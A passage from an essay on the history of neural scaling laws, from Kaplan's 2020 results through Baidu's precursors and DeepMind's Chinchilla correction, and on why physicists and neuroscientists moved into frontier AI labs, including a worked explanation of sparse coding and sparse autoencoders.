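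Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published the main paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in January 2020. They trained many Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most later language models, to predict the next token of a text. The training text was about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. They varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the amount of text from 22 million tokens to the full set. They also varied the depth and width of the networks, the length of text the model could process at once and the batch size.

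Their measure of error was the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. A model with a loss of 3 gives the correct token a probability of about 5% on average (strictly, a geometric average). They found that the loss followed three simple formulas:

- With enough data and training, L = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters.
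- With a large enough model, L = (D_c/D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens.
- With the best use of a compute budget C, L = (C_c/C)^0.050.

These are power laws, so each one is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The exponents determine how quickly a model improves. The constants N_c, D_c and C_c depend on how the researchers split text into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%. A loss of 3 would fall to 2.67, and the average probability of the correct token would rise from about 5% to about 7%. A thousand times the compute cuts the loss by 29%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute. The returns diminish severely but at a steady rate, so a lab that knows the rate can decide whether the next model is worth the money.

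The team used the 2018 work in the third formula. Their raw results gave an exponent of 0.057, but they had trained at a fixed batch size, which was wasteful for some models. They corrected for this using the critical batch size and got 0.050, the figure they recommended for predictions.

The architecture mattered little. A network with six very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a network with 48 narrower layers, the shape of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2. An older type of network, the LSTM, did as well as the Transformer on tokens near the start of a passage but did worse on later ones.

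The most influential part of the paper was its advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to read less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, where C is compute. Ten times the compute should therefore go toward a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". Larger models also learned more from each token, and the way to reach a given loss with the least compute was to train a very large model and stop when its loss was still about 10% above where it would have settled.

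Their formulas imply that some models should be very large relative to their training data. For a compute budget of 1,000 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is a million billion operations a second for a day), far beyond the runs they had fitted, the formulas give a model of about 200 billion parameters trained on roughly one token per parameter.

### Pictures, video and mathematics

One possible objection was that the laws reflected something peculiar to language. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained Transformers on images, video, pictures with captions and computer-generated mathematics problems. The same kind of formula fitted all of them once they had added a constant:

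**L = L_∞ + (x_0/x)^α**

Here x can be model size or compute. L_∞ is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because the data are partly random. Only the rest shrinks with scale, and it shrank faster for simpler data. Ten times the compute cut it by about 35% for images of 8 by 8 pixels and by about 21% for images of 32 by 32. The language results, which came from GPT-3, gave an exponent of 0.048, close to the earlier 0.050. Even with these results, the team could not estimate L_∞ for language.

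The best model size grew with training compute (C) at nearly the same rate in every domain, roughly as C^0.7. This looked like strong support for the advice to favour larger models over more data. However, the same team had produced all the measurements with similar methods, so a shared error would also have appeared in every domain.

Two other results concern whether a lower loss means a more useful model. When the team retrained the image models to classify photographs, accuracy kept improving with size even after the original loss had nearly reached its minimum. In mathematics, by contrast, larger models did better on problems harder than those in training only to the extent that they did better on the training problems, so greater size brought no extra ability to generalise.

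### Why the line should be straight

None of this explained why the loss should follow a power law. Sharma and Kaplan, in the physics department at Johns Hopkins, offered a theory in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020). Real data have far fewer meaningful degrees of freedom than they have raw numbers. A photograph of a face has thousands of pixels, but much of the difference between two such photographs comes from a few things such as pose, lighting and age. The number of these degrees of freedom, d, is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

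The argument then has three steps:

1. Imagine a network as dividing this d-dimensional space into small cubes of side s and fitting a flat surface in each one. Filling the space takes N = s^−d cubes, so N stands for the number of parameters.
2. A flat surface misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s². The loss depends on the square of the miss, so it is proportional to s⁴.
3. Since s = N^(−1/d), the loss falls as N^(−4/d). The exponent should therefore be about 4/d.

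The theory also explains why the law holds over such a wide range. To resolve the data twice as finely, a model needs 2^d times as many parameters. If d is 50, that is about a million billion times as many, so even an enormous increase in size improves resolution only modestly and smoothly.

Sharma and Kaplan checked this by creating artificial tasks whose dimension they could control, and the factor of 4 fitted well. It did not fit language, where the measured exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53 but their direct measurements gave at least 90. They explained that the theory gives 4/d only as a minimum for the exponent, and that the measured dimension may exceed the true one. But a theory that allows such a large gap explains rather little about language, the case that mattered most commercially.

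Kaplan continued this work in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). According to its acknowledgements, Open Philanthropy, which he had advised in 2016, partly funded "JK and US", evidently Kaplan and Sharma.

### A physicist's way of working

This research resembles physics in style. The researchers described a network with billions of parameters by three numbers and ignored most other details. They looked for a straight line over six or more orders of magnitude, where an engineer might have tried to gain 1% on a benchmark. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking any molecule, and hoped that someone would find the "statistical mechanics" beneath their "thermodynamics". The 2018 paper had defined a temperature of training, based on the size of the steps relative to the batch.

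They also chose their formulas as a theorist might. Before writing one equation for the combined effect of model size and data, they listed three conditions it had to meet. Changing how text was split into tokens should only rescale the loss. With unlimited data, the equation should reduce to the law for model size alone, and with unlimited model size, to the law for data alone. The third condition, about how overfitting should fade in very large datasets, was speculative, and they said they would not have had much confidence in it without experiments.

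Kaplan and McCandlish led the project and Amodei gave guidance, but the physicists could not have found the scaling laws without code from machine-learning engineers and researchers. Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford built an efficient version of the Transformer, and Radford, Jeff Wu and Benjamin Chess prepared the text. Radford had already led the work on GPT and GPT-2.

The physics style may matter less than it seems, because people without it wrote very similar papers. But the style probably helps explain why these researchers were drawn to the problem and were willing to extrapolate so far.

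### Scaling as safety work

In Anthropic's film, one founder says OpenAI's safety team took on the scaling research because forecasting AI would help people take the team, and safety as a problem, seriously. Another founder says the team wanted to train models with human feedback, but the models of the time weren't clever enough for this to work, which he calls "the whole reason" for scaling them up. A third reason was that language models might pick up people's unspoken knowledge and values, which another kind of AI system might never learn.

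Forecasting requires a team to measure how models improve, perhaps with small models and without publishing the method. Human feedback requires somebody to build the larger models. A safety researcher could therefore accept the case for forecasting and still think it unwise to build larger models for human feedback.

By the time of the film, the founders ran a company whose business depended on safety and scaling going together. Some evidence from the time of the research does support their account. The 2018 paper thanks the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for its initial ideas, and the 2020 paper thanks him and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on forecasting AI. But neither paper's discussion section mentions safety, and the one in the 2020 paper suggests ways of spreading larger models over more machines. The safety motive may well have been sincere, but the team published capabilities work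 by any ordinary definition.

The laws were also of limited use for forecasting danger, since they predict a model's loss rather than what it can do. Even a precise forecast of the loss would not show whether a model could help somebody write malware. Kaplan and colleagues themselves warned that a smooth fall in the loss might hide abrupt changes in ability.

The laws were more directly useful to engineers. The founders recall that much the same group worked on GPT-2, then the scaling laws, then GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest model in the scaling study. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, says the advice to grow models faster than data led to large models such as GPT-3. Kaplan co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, and the Hertz Foundation calls him instrumental in building the model, though its profile is promotional.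 OpenAI had already pursued larger models from GPT to GPT-2, but the laws made a hundredfold increase look like a calculated expense.

### Baidu had the power law in 2017

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu reported power laws in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), more than two years before OpenAI's main paper. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasingly large portions of their datasets, using the equivalent of about 50 years on a single graphics processor. In all four areas, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. For language modelling, the exponents were between 0.066 and 0.095. OpenAI later found an exponent of 0.095 for data, but the match is partly luck because the two teams used different networks and split text differently.

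The Baidu team also found that a better architecture lowered the whole line without making it steeper, and that the best model size grew predictably with the amount of data. They recommended using the curves to plan spending on data and computers. Much of what seems physicist-like in the OpenAI paper was therefore already in the Baidu team's work.

The two teams were closely connected. Greg Diamos, one of the Baidu authors, had in 2014 urged his colleagues to hire Amodei. The Baidu paper cites a 2016 speech-recognition study, led by Amodei, in which a model's errors fell as a power of the amount of training data. Amodei had therefore helped to find one of these laws before he worked on safety. McCandlish and colleagues thanked Hestness and another Baidu author, Heewoo Jun, for comments on their draft, and said that the Baidu paper had addressed the same broad question. By 2020 Jun was also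 an author of OpenAI's paper on images and video.

A second group came closer still. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, worked mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and posted their results in September 2019, four months before OpenAI's. They wanted a single formula for the effect of model size and data together, and for all but very small models and datasets they proposed:

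**error ≈ a/n^α + b/m^β + c**

Here n is the amount of data, m is the size of the model, and a, b, c, α and β are constants to be fitted. They tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets. Using models with one sixteenth of the parameters, trained on one eighth of the data, they predicted the error at full size to within about 5% on ImageNet and on a large collection of Wikipedia articles. They arrived at the formula much as the physicists did, by listing the conditions it had to satisfy in extreme cases.

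Kaplan and colleagues say in a footnote that this paper appeared after they had completed their own work. If so, the two groups found the joint law independently and within months of each other, which is strong evidence that the discovery did not depend on either group.

The OpenAI paper did go further in two ways. Its largest model had about 37 times as many parameters as the largest language model in the MIT-led study and was trained on about 200 times as much text. The paper also turned the laws into a rule for dividing a compute budget, which neither of the other groups had done, though it cites Aran Komatsuzaki's 2019 paper *One Epoch Is All You Need* for parallel findings on how to allocate compute.

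### DeepMind corrects the advice

The rule for dividing compute between model size and data was the most original part of the programme, but it turned out to be wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and more than 16 billion parameters. They found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute.

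| | Model, 10 times the compute | Text, 10 times the compute | Model, 1,000 times the compute | Text, 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule, 2020 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 155 times | 6.5 times |
| DeepMind's rule, 2022 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 32 times | 32 times |

The rules differ modestly for a tenfold increase in computing power, but the gap compounds. After a thousandfold increase, the older rule calls for a model almost five times as large as the newer one does, trained on about a fifth as much text.

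DeepMind tested its rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on four times as much text. It beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks and, being smaller, was cheaper to run. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the rule calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two.

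The OpenAI paper contains a hint of the error. The researchers noticed that their laws contradicted each other at very large scales. If the amount of text grew as slowly as they advised, the shortage of data would eventually stop the loss from falling as fast as their compute law predicted. They suggested that the point where the two predictions crossed, at around a trillion parameters, might show where models had learned everything that text could reliably teach. In hindsight, their advice to increase data so slowly could also explain the contradiction. If data grow as the square root of compute, their data law makes the loss fall as C^−0.048, almost exactly the rate in their compute law, and the contradiction nearly disappears.

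Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), attribute much of the mistake to the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They had left out the embeddings, a table that holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, because doing so made the lines straighter. This table holds most of the parameters in small models but only a small share in large ones. One of their small models, with two layers, had about 0.4 million parameters by their count and another 6.4 million in the table. A model the size of GPT-2 was about 3,750 times as large by their count, but only about 230 times as large with the table included. Leaving out the table therefore exaggerated how fast model size was growing, and the team fitted its rule to models small enough for this to distort the result.

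Other explanations concern the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used one learning-rate schedule for all their runs and judged the choice "mostly irrelevant". Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the schedule should match the length of the run, and that failing to match it had biased the older result. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), however, Tomer Porian and colleagues found that matching the decay of the learning rate to the run was not essential to explaining the difference. They reproduced the older rule and then obtained the newer one with three changes: they counted the computation in the network's last layer, shortened the period in which the learning rate warms up, and tuned the training settings separately for each model size.

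Ignoring details had made the scaling laws simple, but it also made the advice drawn from them wrong. The laws still held, since loss fell predictably with scale, but one line had the wrong slope, and labs were using that line to choose the size of their most expensive models.

### Where the laws stand now

DeepMind's analysis had problems too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data behind one of DeepMind's three methods and showed that the published confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Refitting the data brought that method into line with the other two, which strengthened the rule that model size and training data should grow equally. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the central advice still holds.

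Labs still often depart from the rule on purpose. It gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a company that expects millions of customers also has to pay to run the model. A smaller model trained on more text than the rule recommends costs more to train to the same quality but less to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this overtraining as common in later models.

The forecasting has held up well. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law with a constant, the form Henighan and colleagues used, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run began, it used the formula to predict GPT-4's final loss, and the prediction was accurate. This is the clearest evidence that the physicists' approach became part of how a frontier lab works, though the prediction covered only pretraining, not the later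 stages of training.

Theorists still haven't agreed on why the laws hold, though since 2022 they have proposed several simplified models of learning that produce power laws. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) applies a method physicists use to work out how a system's behaviour changes with the scale at which they examine it.

### What others would have found, and when

Baidu researchers found the power law in data across four fields in 2017, independently of the safety team, and Amodei's own earlier example came from a job in speech recognition. The joint law for size and data would have appeared in September 2019 anyway. The gradient noise scale had precursors, and McCandlish and colleagues praise another group's thorough, parallel study of batch size. Their simple way of measuring the noise scale was new and convenient, but other engineers were already finding the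 same limits on batch size by experiment.

It is harder to say when someone else would have found the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. DeepMind published a better rule in 2022, but it was responding to OpenAI's 2020 paper, so that date doesn't show when it would have found one independently. Without OpenAI's paper, the question might have waited longer, or it might have come up as soon as a company had to plan a training run costing millions of dollars, as several were preparing to do. The paper seems to have brought the rule forward by one or two years, but not all of that lead was useful, because its answer was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the large models of the time had been trained on far too little text. OpenAI's advice probably led companies to build very large models sooner, but also to waste some of the compute they used to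 train them.

GPT-3 is stronger evidence of the physicists' influence than any formula. Baidu published a power law and called for more computing power in 2017, but it did not build GPT-3. Publishing a trend is easier than persuading a company to spend a fortune on the assumption that it will continue for another factor of 100. Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei believed the trend would continue, and by 2020 Amodei had the authority to act on that belief. Radford and his colleagues might have kept enlarging their models without a scaling law, but probably in smaller steps. If the physicists brought GPT-3 forward by a year, which is a guess, that mattered more than having the equations a few months early.

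## Physicists who moved to AI without a safety motive

Kaplan seems to have left physics mainly because he expected AI to matter enormously. Other physicists have since moved for similarly ordinary reasons, such as better career prospects or more interesting problems, and do not mention the dangers of AI when they explain why. The more common these moves are, the more likely it is that a physicist who came for safety would have come anyway. The net addition to frontier AI from safety-motivated physicists would then be smaller than their total number.

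### A theorist chooses between AI and quantum computing

Shunyu Yao joined Anthropic on 1 October 2024 after a short postdoc in theoretical physics at Berkeley. He had a doctorate from Stanford and had worked on quantum chaos and black holes. He resigned in September 2025 and started at Google DeepMind ten days later. Yao (2025) explains both moves in *My infant year as an AI researcher*.

He left physics mostly because he wanted a field with more opportunities for young people. He admired theoretical physics as training, but thought it had been short of experiments for many years. Without experiments, theorists struggle to judge whether an idea is important and can't settle disagreements by testing. He narrowed his options to AI and quantum computing. He expected quantum computing to become important, but chose AI because he thought the main bottleneck in quantum computing was experimental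 hardware.

Yao compares AI research with the early study of heat. In the 17th century nobody knew what heat was, but experimenters still established Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume at a fixed temperature. Laws like this later helped people build and understand heat engines. Nobody has a reliable theory of large neural networks either, he says, but systematic experiments have already produced useful regularities such as the scaling laws.

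Yao does not mention safety anywhere in this account. He calls Anthropic one of the best places for a physicist to start in AI, and he remembers the excitement of seeing his research immediately improve a frontier model. Although Anthropic is the lab best known for its concern with safety, he worked on capabilities there from the start. On his website, he describes his research at Anthropic as "mostly focus on improving model capabilities". He worked on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. His contributions made Claude 3.7 better at coding and using software tools, and he worked on the training algorithms for the Claude 4 models.

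The simplest reading of his silence on safety is that safety played little or no part in his move, though there is some reason for caution. He meant to write the post soon after joining, but was too busy and finished it only after resigning. By then he strongly disagreed with Anthropic's public statements about China, which he gives as about 40% of his reason for leaving. (The other 60% mostly involves internal information he can't share.) Someone who leaves on these terms may not feel like praising the company's mission. But he is warm about Anthropic in other respects, and his complaints about physics have nothing to do with that disagreement.

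It is less clear what he would have done if Anthropic had not existed. Anthropic was his first AI job, and his only one until he left for Google DeepMind a year later. He says he settled on AI before he settled on an employer, so he would presumably have applied elsewhere. Google DeepMind hired him after he had helped train several versions of Claude, and it might not have wanted a black-hole theorist with no AI experience. He would probably still have found a way into AI, perhaps more slowly, in which case Anthropic mainly changed where he started.

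If he would not have found one, a safety-branded lab added a capabilities researcher to the field without persuading him of anything about safety. A count of only the people who say they came for safety would not include him.

### Physicists at Google and OpenAI

Dan Roberts, a theoretical physicist with a doctorate from MIT, became interested in machine learning before AI safety had much of a following. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, recorded just before he joined OpenAI in 2024, he says that he took an AI class as an undergraduate and dismissed the subject. The class taught mostly hand-written rules, which seemed to him to have little to do with intelligence. Around 2010 or 2011, as a graduate student in Britain, he discovered machine learning, in which a flexible algorithm adapts to examples. This approach borrowed a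 lot from physics and made sense to him scientifically.

He describes his motive as curiosity. He had gone into physics to learn how the world works, and AI gave him a similar way to study what it means to be intelligent. He also thinks the methods of physics suit AI, because physicists are used to moving quickly between theory and experiment, and researchers who train neural networks can do the same.

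The mathematics of physics also applies to neural networks. Roberts wrote a book with Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin that treats a neural network much as physicists treat a gas, starting with the individual weights and working up to the behaviour of the whole network. Averages over very many parts are often simple, which is one reason he thinks people can understand neural networks.

Roberts first looked for a startup that suited him. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, told him that the best physicists of the 1940s had gone to the Manhattan Project, and that OpenAI was now the equivalent. Roberts specified that the comparison was about the project's scale and organisation, not its harm. A physicist worried about AI might take the same comparison as a reason to stay away. Roberts was excited about OpenAI because he thought further progress would require new ideas as well as larger models, and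 that work on those ideas could have a lot of influence.

He also mentions an argument circulating among theorists that a physicist who badly wants a physics question answered might do best to work on AI, since AI may answer it sooner than physicists could. He isn't sure how seriously anyone takes this argument.

Adam Brown had a longer career in physics before he moved to AI. According to the Aspen Center for Physics' *Meet Our Physicists*, he held posts at Princeton and Stanford, joined Google in 2018 and now leads Blueshift, a Google DeepMind team that works on scientific reasoning. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he declines to present his career as a neat story and gives no explicit reason for the move, but he compares the effect of working in each field.

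Brown says that if he hadn't written one of his physics papers, perhaps nobody else would have written it for years. He guesses that high-energy theory has only 100 to 300 people, all quite specialised. He thinks somebody else would soon have done his work in AI, but that bringing AI forward by even a few days could matter more than all his physics papers, because AI will change the world so much, "hopefully for the better". People in effective altruism make this kind of calculation about their careers. Someone who thinks the world needs more time to prepare for AI could accept Brown's arithmetic and count those few days as a harm done by his move.

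Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who finished a doctorate in applied physics at Harvard in 2016, moved to AI for practical reasons. He says in Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026) that he had expected to stay in academia, but he saw professors spending much of their time on grant proposals and did not think he was a good writer. His best friend from college told him that he could do more theoretical physics at Google than at a university. Cubuk went to Google Brain and later co-founded Periodic Labs, a startup that uses AI to speed up physics research.

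These are only a few people, and someone interviewed about physics may not mention every motive. But they show that physicists had ways into AI that didn't depend on safety, and that Google offered one before Anthropic existed.

### Leaving physics was already normal

Most people with physics doctorates eventually work outside universities. Among those who had earned their degrees 10 to 14 years earlier, 45% worked in the private sector and 43% in academia, according to a careers poster from the physics honour society Sigma Pi Sigma (2017), published before the recent boom in AI.

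Physicists' first job after a doctorate is often temporary. The figures in Sigma Pi Sigma's *Career Paths for Physicists* come mostly from American Institute of Physics (AIP) surveys of the classes of 2021 and 2022. Of the new doctorates who stayed in the United States, 55% took a temporary post, such as a postdoc, and 43% took a potentially permanent one. Only 15% of the potentially permanent jobs were academic. So about 6% of these doctorates went straight into a potentially permanent academic job, while about 31% went into a potentially permanent job in the private sector.

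The surveys track graduates, not vacancies, so they do not show how many people with doctorates compete for each permanent academic post. But a physicist who wants to become a professor typically spends five to seven years on a doctorate and then does at least one postdoc, with no guarantee of a permanent job.

New PhDs in potentially permanent private-sector jobs earned a median of $125,000, compared with $66,000 for those in similar academic jobs. Physics Today's *Business, STEM jobs offer strong starting salaries to new physics PhDs* reports that business jobs paid the most in a broader set of surveys of the classes of 2018 to 2022, with a median starting salary of $132,000. When he advised Open Philanthropy in 2016, Kaplan named pay as one reason physicists leave.

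Political pressure on universities may also have contributed. Vithanage, a doctoral candidate, told APS News (2025), a publication of the American Physical Society, that he had always planned to work in industry, partly for the money. He added that the Trump administration's scrutiny of university funding made industry seem safer in the short term.

Most of these pressures existed well before the AI boom. *Physics Doctorates* (Mulvey and Pold, 2019), a report for AIP, found that the share of new physics PhDs who took postdocs fell from 67% in 2004 to 45% for the class of 2016. In a companion report, Mulvey (2019) put the median private-sector salary for the classes of 2015 and 2016 at $105,000. The later figure of $125,000 is 19% higher, but nearly all of the increase is due to inflation.

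Physicists therefore had much the same reasons to leave academia in 2016 as in 2022. It seems very likely that far more of them now go into AI, probably mostly because of what AI began to offer them.

### Finance took them first

Roberts says that physicists who left academia used to go into quantitative finance, and later into data science. Finance suited their mathematical training. The standard equation for pricing options, for instance, can take the same form as the equation for heat flow.

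This older route matters for the counterfactual because a physicist who would otherwise have joined a hedge fund adds a person to frontier AI, before accounting for anyone they displace.

Dwarkesh Patel raised this worry with Dario Amodei in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, asking whether Anthropic was drawing in people who would have gone into finance and who might later leave to start their own AI projects. Yao left for Google DeepMind two years later, which was close to what Patel described, although Yao joined an existing competitor.

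Amodei replied that finance had been the fashionable choice 20 years earlier and machine learning was now. He said physicists were already interested, so much of the movement would have happened without Anthropic. But he conceded that some of it would not have, and that Anthropic was adding to the competition for physicists. He regarded this as a side effect of deciding to build frontier models.

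He has an obvious motive to believe that most of these people would have entered AI anyway, so his concession is stronger evidence than his reassurance. The concession also fits the simple supply-and-demand model of the labour market.

In the same interview, Amodei said that Anthropic might have 30 or 40 physicists. He explained that several founders came from physics and hired people they knew, and that physicists learned machine learning quickly. His figure is an offhand estimate for one company, and frontier labs do not seem to publish regular counts of their physicists.

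Researchers could try to count the moves by looking for people who published in physics and later in machine learning. This would work better for the 2010s than for recent years. Yao says that people doing core research at the labs no longer write papers, so this count could miss someone like him.

### How many would have come anyway

AIP's survey of the class of 2024 is the best available measure of the wider flow of physicists into AI. Among physics graduates who entered the workforce that year, almost one in five with doctorates and one in 12 with bachelor's degrees were working in AI development, according to APS News' *AIP report* (2025). The survey was the first to measure this among recent physics graduates, so no comparable figure exists for the years before 2020.

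"AI development" includes a lot of work that has little to do with frontier labs. One respondent built camera systems for self-driving cars. Another, a postdoc who used large AI models to estimate the distances to galaxies, had not really left physics. The share who switched fields must therefore be lower than one in five, and the share who joined a frontier lab is probably much lower.

About 8,600 students earned physics bachelor's degrees in the United States in the 2021–22 academic year. Sigma Pi Sigma says that about 13% of people with physics bachelor's degrees go on to a physics doctorate, which would mean roughly 1,100 new PhDs a year, not counting people who took their first degree abroad. If nearly a fifth of them develop AI, that is about 200 people a year. Even if only one in ten of those reached a frontier lab, which is a guess, the labs would gain about 20 new physics PhDs a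 year from American universities alone. Anthropic took more than two years to assemble its 30 or 40 physicists, and some of them had finished their doctorates long before.

The rate for all new doctorates is only a starting point for estimating what a particular safety-motivated physicist would have done. Physicists who can get an offer from Anthropic are unusually able and in most cases already interested in AI, so they are more likely than the average graduate to find another job in the field. Yao, for example, had other options.

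But people who fear AI may be pickier about where they work. Yao moved to Google DeepMind with no apparent worry about speeding up AI, whereas a physicist who joined Anthropic because it seemed careful might have refused to work for a competitor. Using physicists with no safety motive as a guide therefore probably overstates how likely the safety-motivated ones were to enter AI anyway.

Allowing for both points, perhaps a third to a half of the physicists who have joined frontier labs since 2023 because of safety concerns would have joined one anyway. This is a judgement based on a handful of careers and one broad survey, and the true share could easily fall outside that range.

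Concern about safety may have contributed to the recent flow of physicists into AI. Yao cites scaling laws as one thing that made AI research resemble physics, and physicists on OpenAI's safety team produced some of the best-known ones. Those physicists also helped to build GPT-3, and several of them founded the company that hired Yao. Without the safety argument, AI might have looked less attractive to a young theorist in 2024, and fewer physicists would have entered the field for reasons unrelated to safety. How many fewer depends on how quickly Baidu, Google or somebody else would have done the same work.

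Before 2020, the baseline was probably much lower. Many physicists were leaving academia, but there were few frontier AI jobs. Anthropic did not exist, and a career in large language models looked risky. Physicists could more easily find work in data science or finance. Some, including Brown and Cubuk, went to Google anyway, but of the physicists who might have joined a frontier lab over safety then, perhaps only one in ten would have joined one without that concern.

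The low rate for typical physicists in 2016 greatly understates the chances that Amodei and Kaplan would enter AI. Amodei was already working in AI before he took up safety, and Kaplan had a close friend in the field who kept showing him results.

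## Neuroscientists who moved into research on the inner workings of AI models

Yao and other physicists joined frontier labs to make models more capable. Anthropic also hired scientists for interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a trained network, at a time when few companies funded such work. Training sets a network's billions of parameters, but nobody can simply read them to learn what procedure the network carries out.

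Jack Lindsey left neuroscience and now leads a team at Anthropic that studies personality traits, emotions and awareness of context in language models. In *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), a podcast conversation with his father, he says a big reason he left was that neuroscience is "just way too hard". Neuroscientists can record only some of an animal's neurons for a limited time, and they have to get the animal to perform the task. Researchers studying a language model can record every artificial neuron (a simple unit that combines numbers and passes on the result) and repeat the task as often as they like. Lindsey admits that even with complete access, researchers still don't really understand what is going on inside the models.

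### From the visual cortex to the sparse autoencoder

Recording every neuron is of limited use if single neurons have no clear meaning. In a language model, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a single concept may involve many neurons. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many of them. The patterns overlap, but they interfere little with each other as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

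Neuroscience already had a method for finding such patterns. In 1996 and 1997, Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to explain why many cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place and angle. They proposed that the brain represents each scene by activating only a few of the many cells available, an idea called sparse coding. When they had a program represent small patches of natural photographs this way, it learned elements that looked like short edges, much like those the cells respond to.

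The program tries to make the following cost as small as possible:

**cost = |x − (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m)|² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_m|)**

Here x is the list of numbers to explain, such as the brightness of the pixels in a patch or the activity of a layer of artificial neurons. Each d is a pattern with a length of 1, and the a in front of it measures how strongly that pattern is active. There are m patterns, usually more than there are numbers in x.

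The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large when the active patterns add up to something unlike x. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, many different combinations of patterns would rebuild x perfectly, and nothing would favor one over another. With only the penalty, the program would switch every pattern off. The patterns need a fixed length because the program could otherwise reduce the penalty by making them longer and their activity weaker. Some versions penalize the number of active patterns instead of the size of their activity.

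Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activity (3, 4), and the program has learned three patterns: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activity perfectly with A at strength 3 and B at strength 4, or with C alone at strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first description and 0.5 for the second, so the program uses C.

It can do slightly better with C at 4.95, because this lowers the penalty by 0.005 and adds an error of only 0.0025. So a penalty on size makes features look a little weaker than they are. If λ were 10 or more, the best choice would be to switch off all three patterns and explain nothing.

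The penalty rests on the assumption that the description with less activity is right, and that assumption could be wrong. If A and B stood for two concepts that were both present, the program would still report C.

Sparse coding searches for the best activities for every new x, which is slow when there are billions of examples. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a small network. Its first layer, the encoder, calculates all the activities in one step and sets any negative ones to zero. Its second layer, the decoder, adds up the patterns to rebuild x. Training adjusts both layers to lower the same loss. Researchers call the resulting patterns features.

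In *Inside the Mind of an AI Model* (2025), an episode of the podcast *What's Your Problem?*, Joshua Batson of Anthropic says that his colleagues found 30 million features in one model, which was still far from all of them. One was active on both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When they kept this feature switched on, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. Asked for a recipe for a dinner date, it suggested pasta the colour of a sunset over the Pacific. Switching the feature on gives better evidence than listing the passages on which it is active, because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

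### Four scientists and their reasons

Trenton Bricken came to interpretability through sparse coding. He had gone to Harvard to apply machine learning to protein design. In his first year he cancelled a laboratory placement and worked without an adviser to compare the cerebellum with the attention operation in language models. He then studied sparsity in artificial neural networks, inspired by sparsity in the brain.

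While working on it, Bricken happened to meet Tristan Hume in a group of people chatting at a conference. Anthropic was then doing closely related work, trying to make fewer neurons in a layer active at once, and Bricken shared drafts of his paper with Hume. According to *Trenton Bricken CV*, he went to Berkeley in September 2022 to work with Olshausen and others, and started as a resident at Anthropic in January 2023. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says he moved because his research closely matched the team's, and doesn't mention safety as a reason. He thinks he would probably have applied to Anthropic anyway, but at least a year later.

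That is an estimate of what he would have done without the chance meeting, not of what he would have done if Anthropic had not existed. He might have stayed in academic neuroscience or gone back to proteins. He has since moved closer to safety work. In his profile for a training programme, *Trenton Bricken*, he says he works on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where he is getting Claude to audit models for misalignment automatically.

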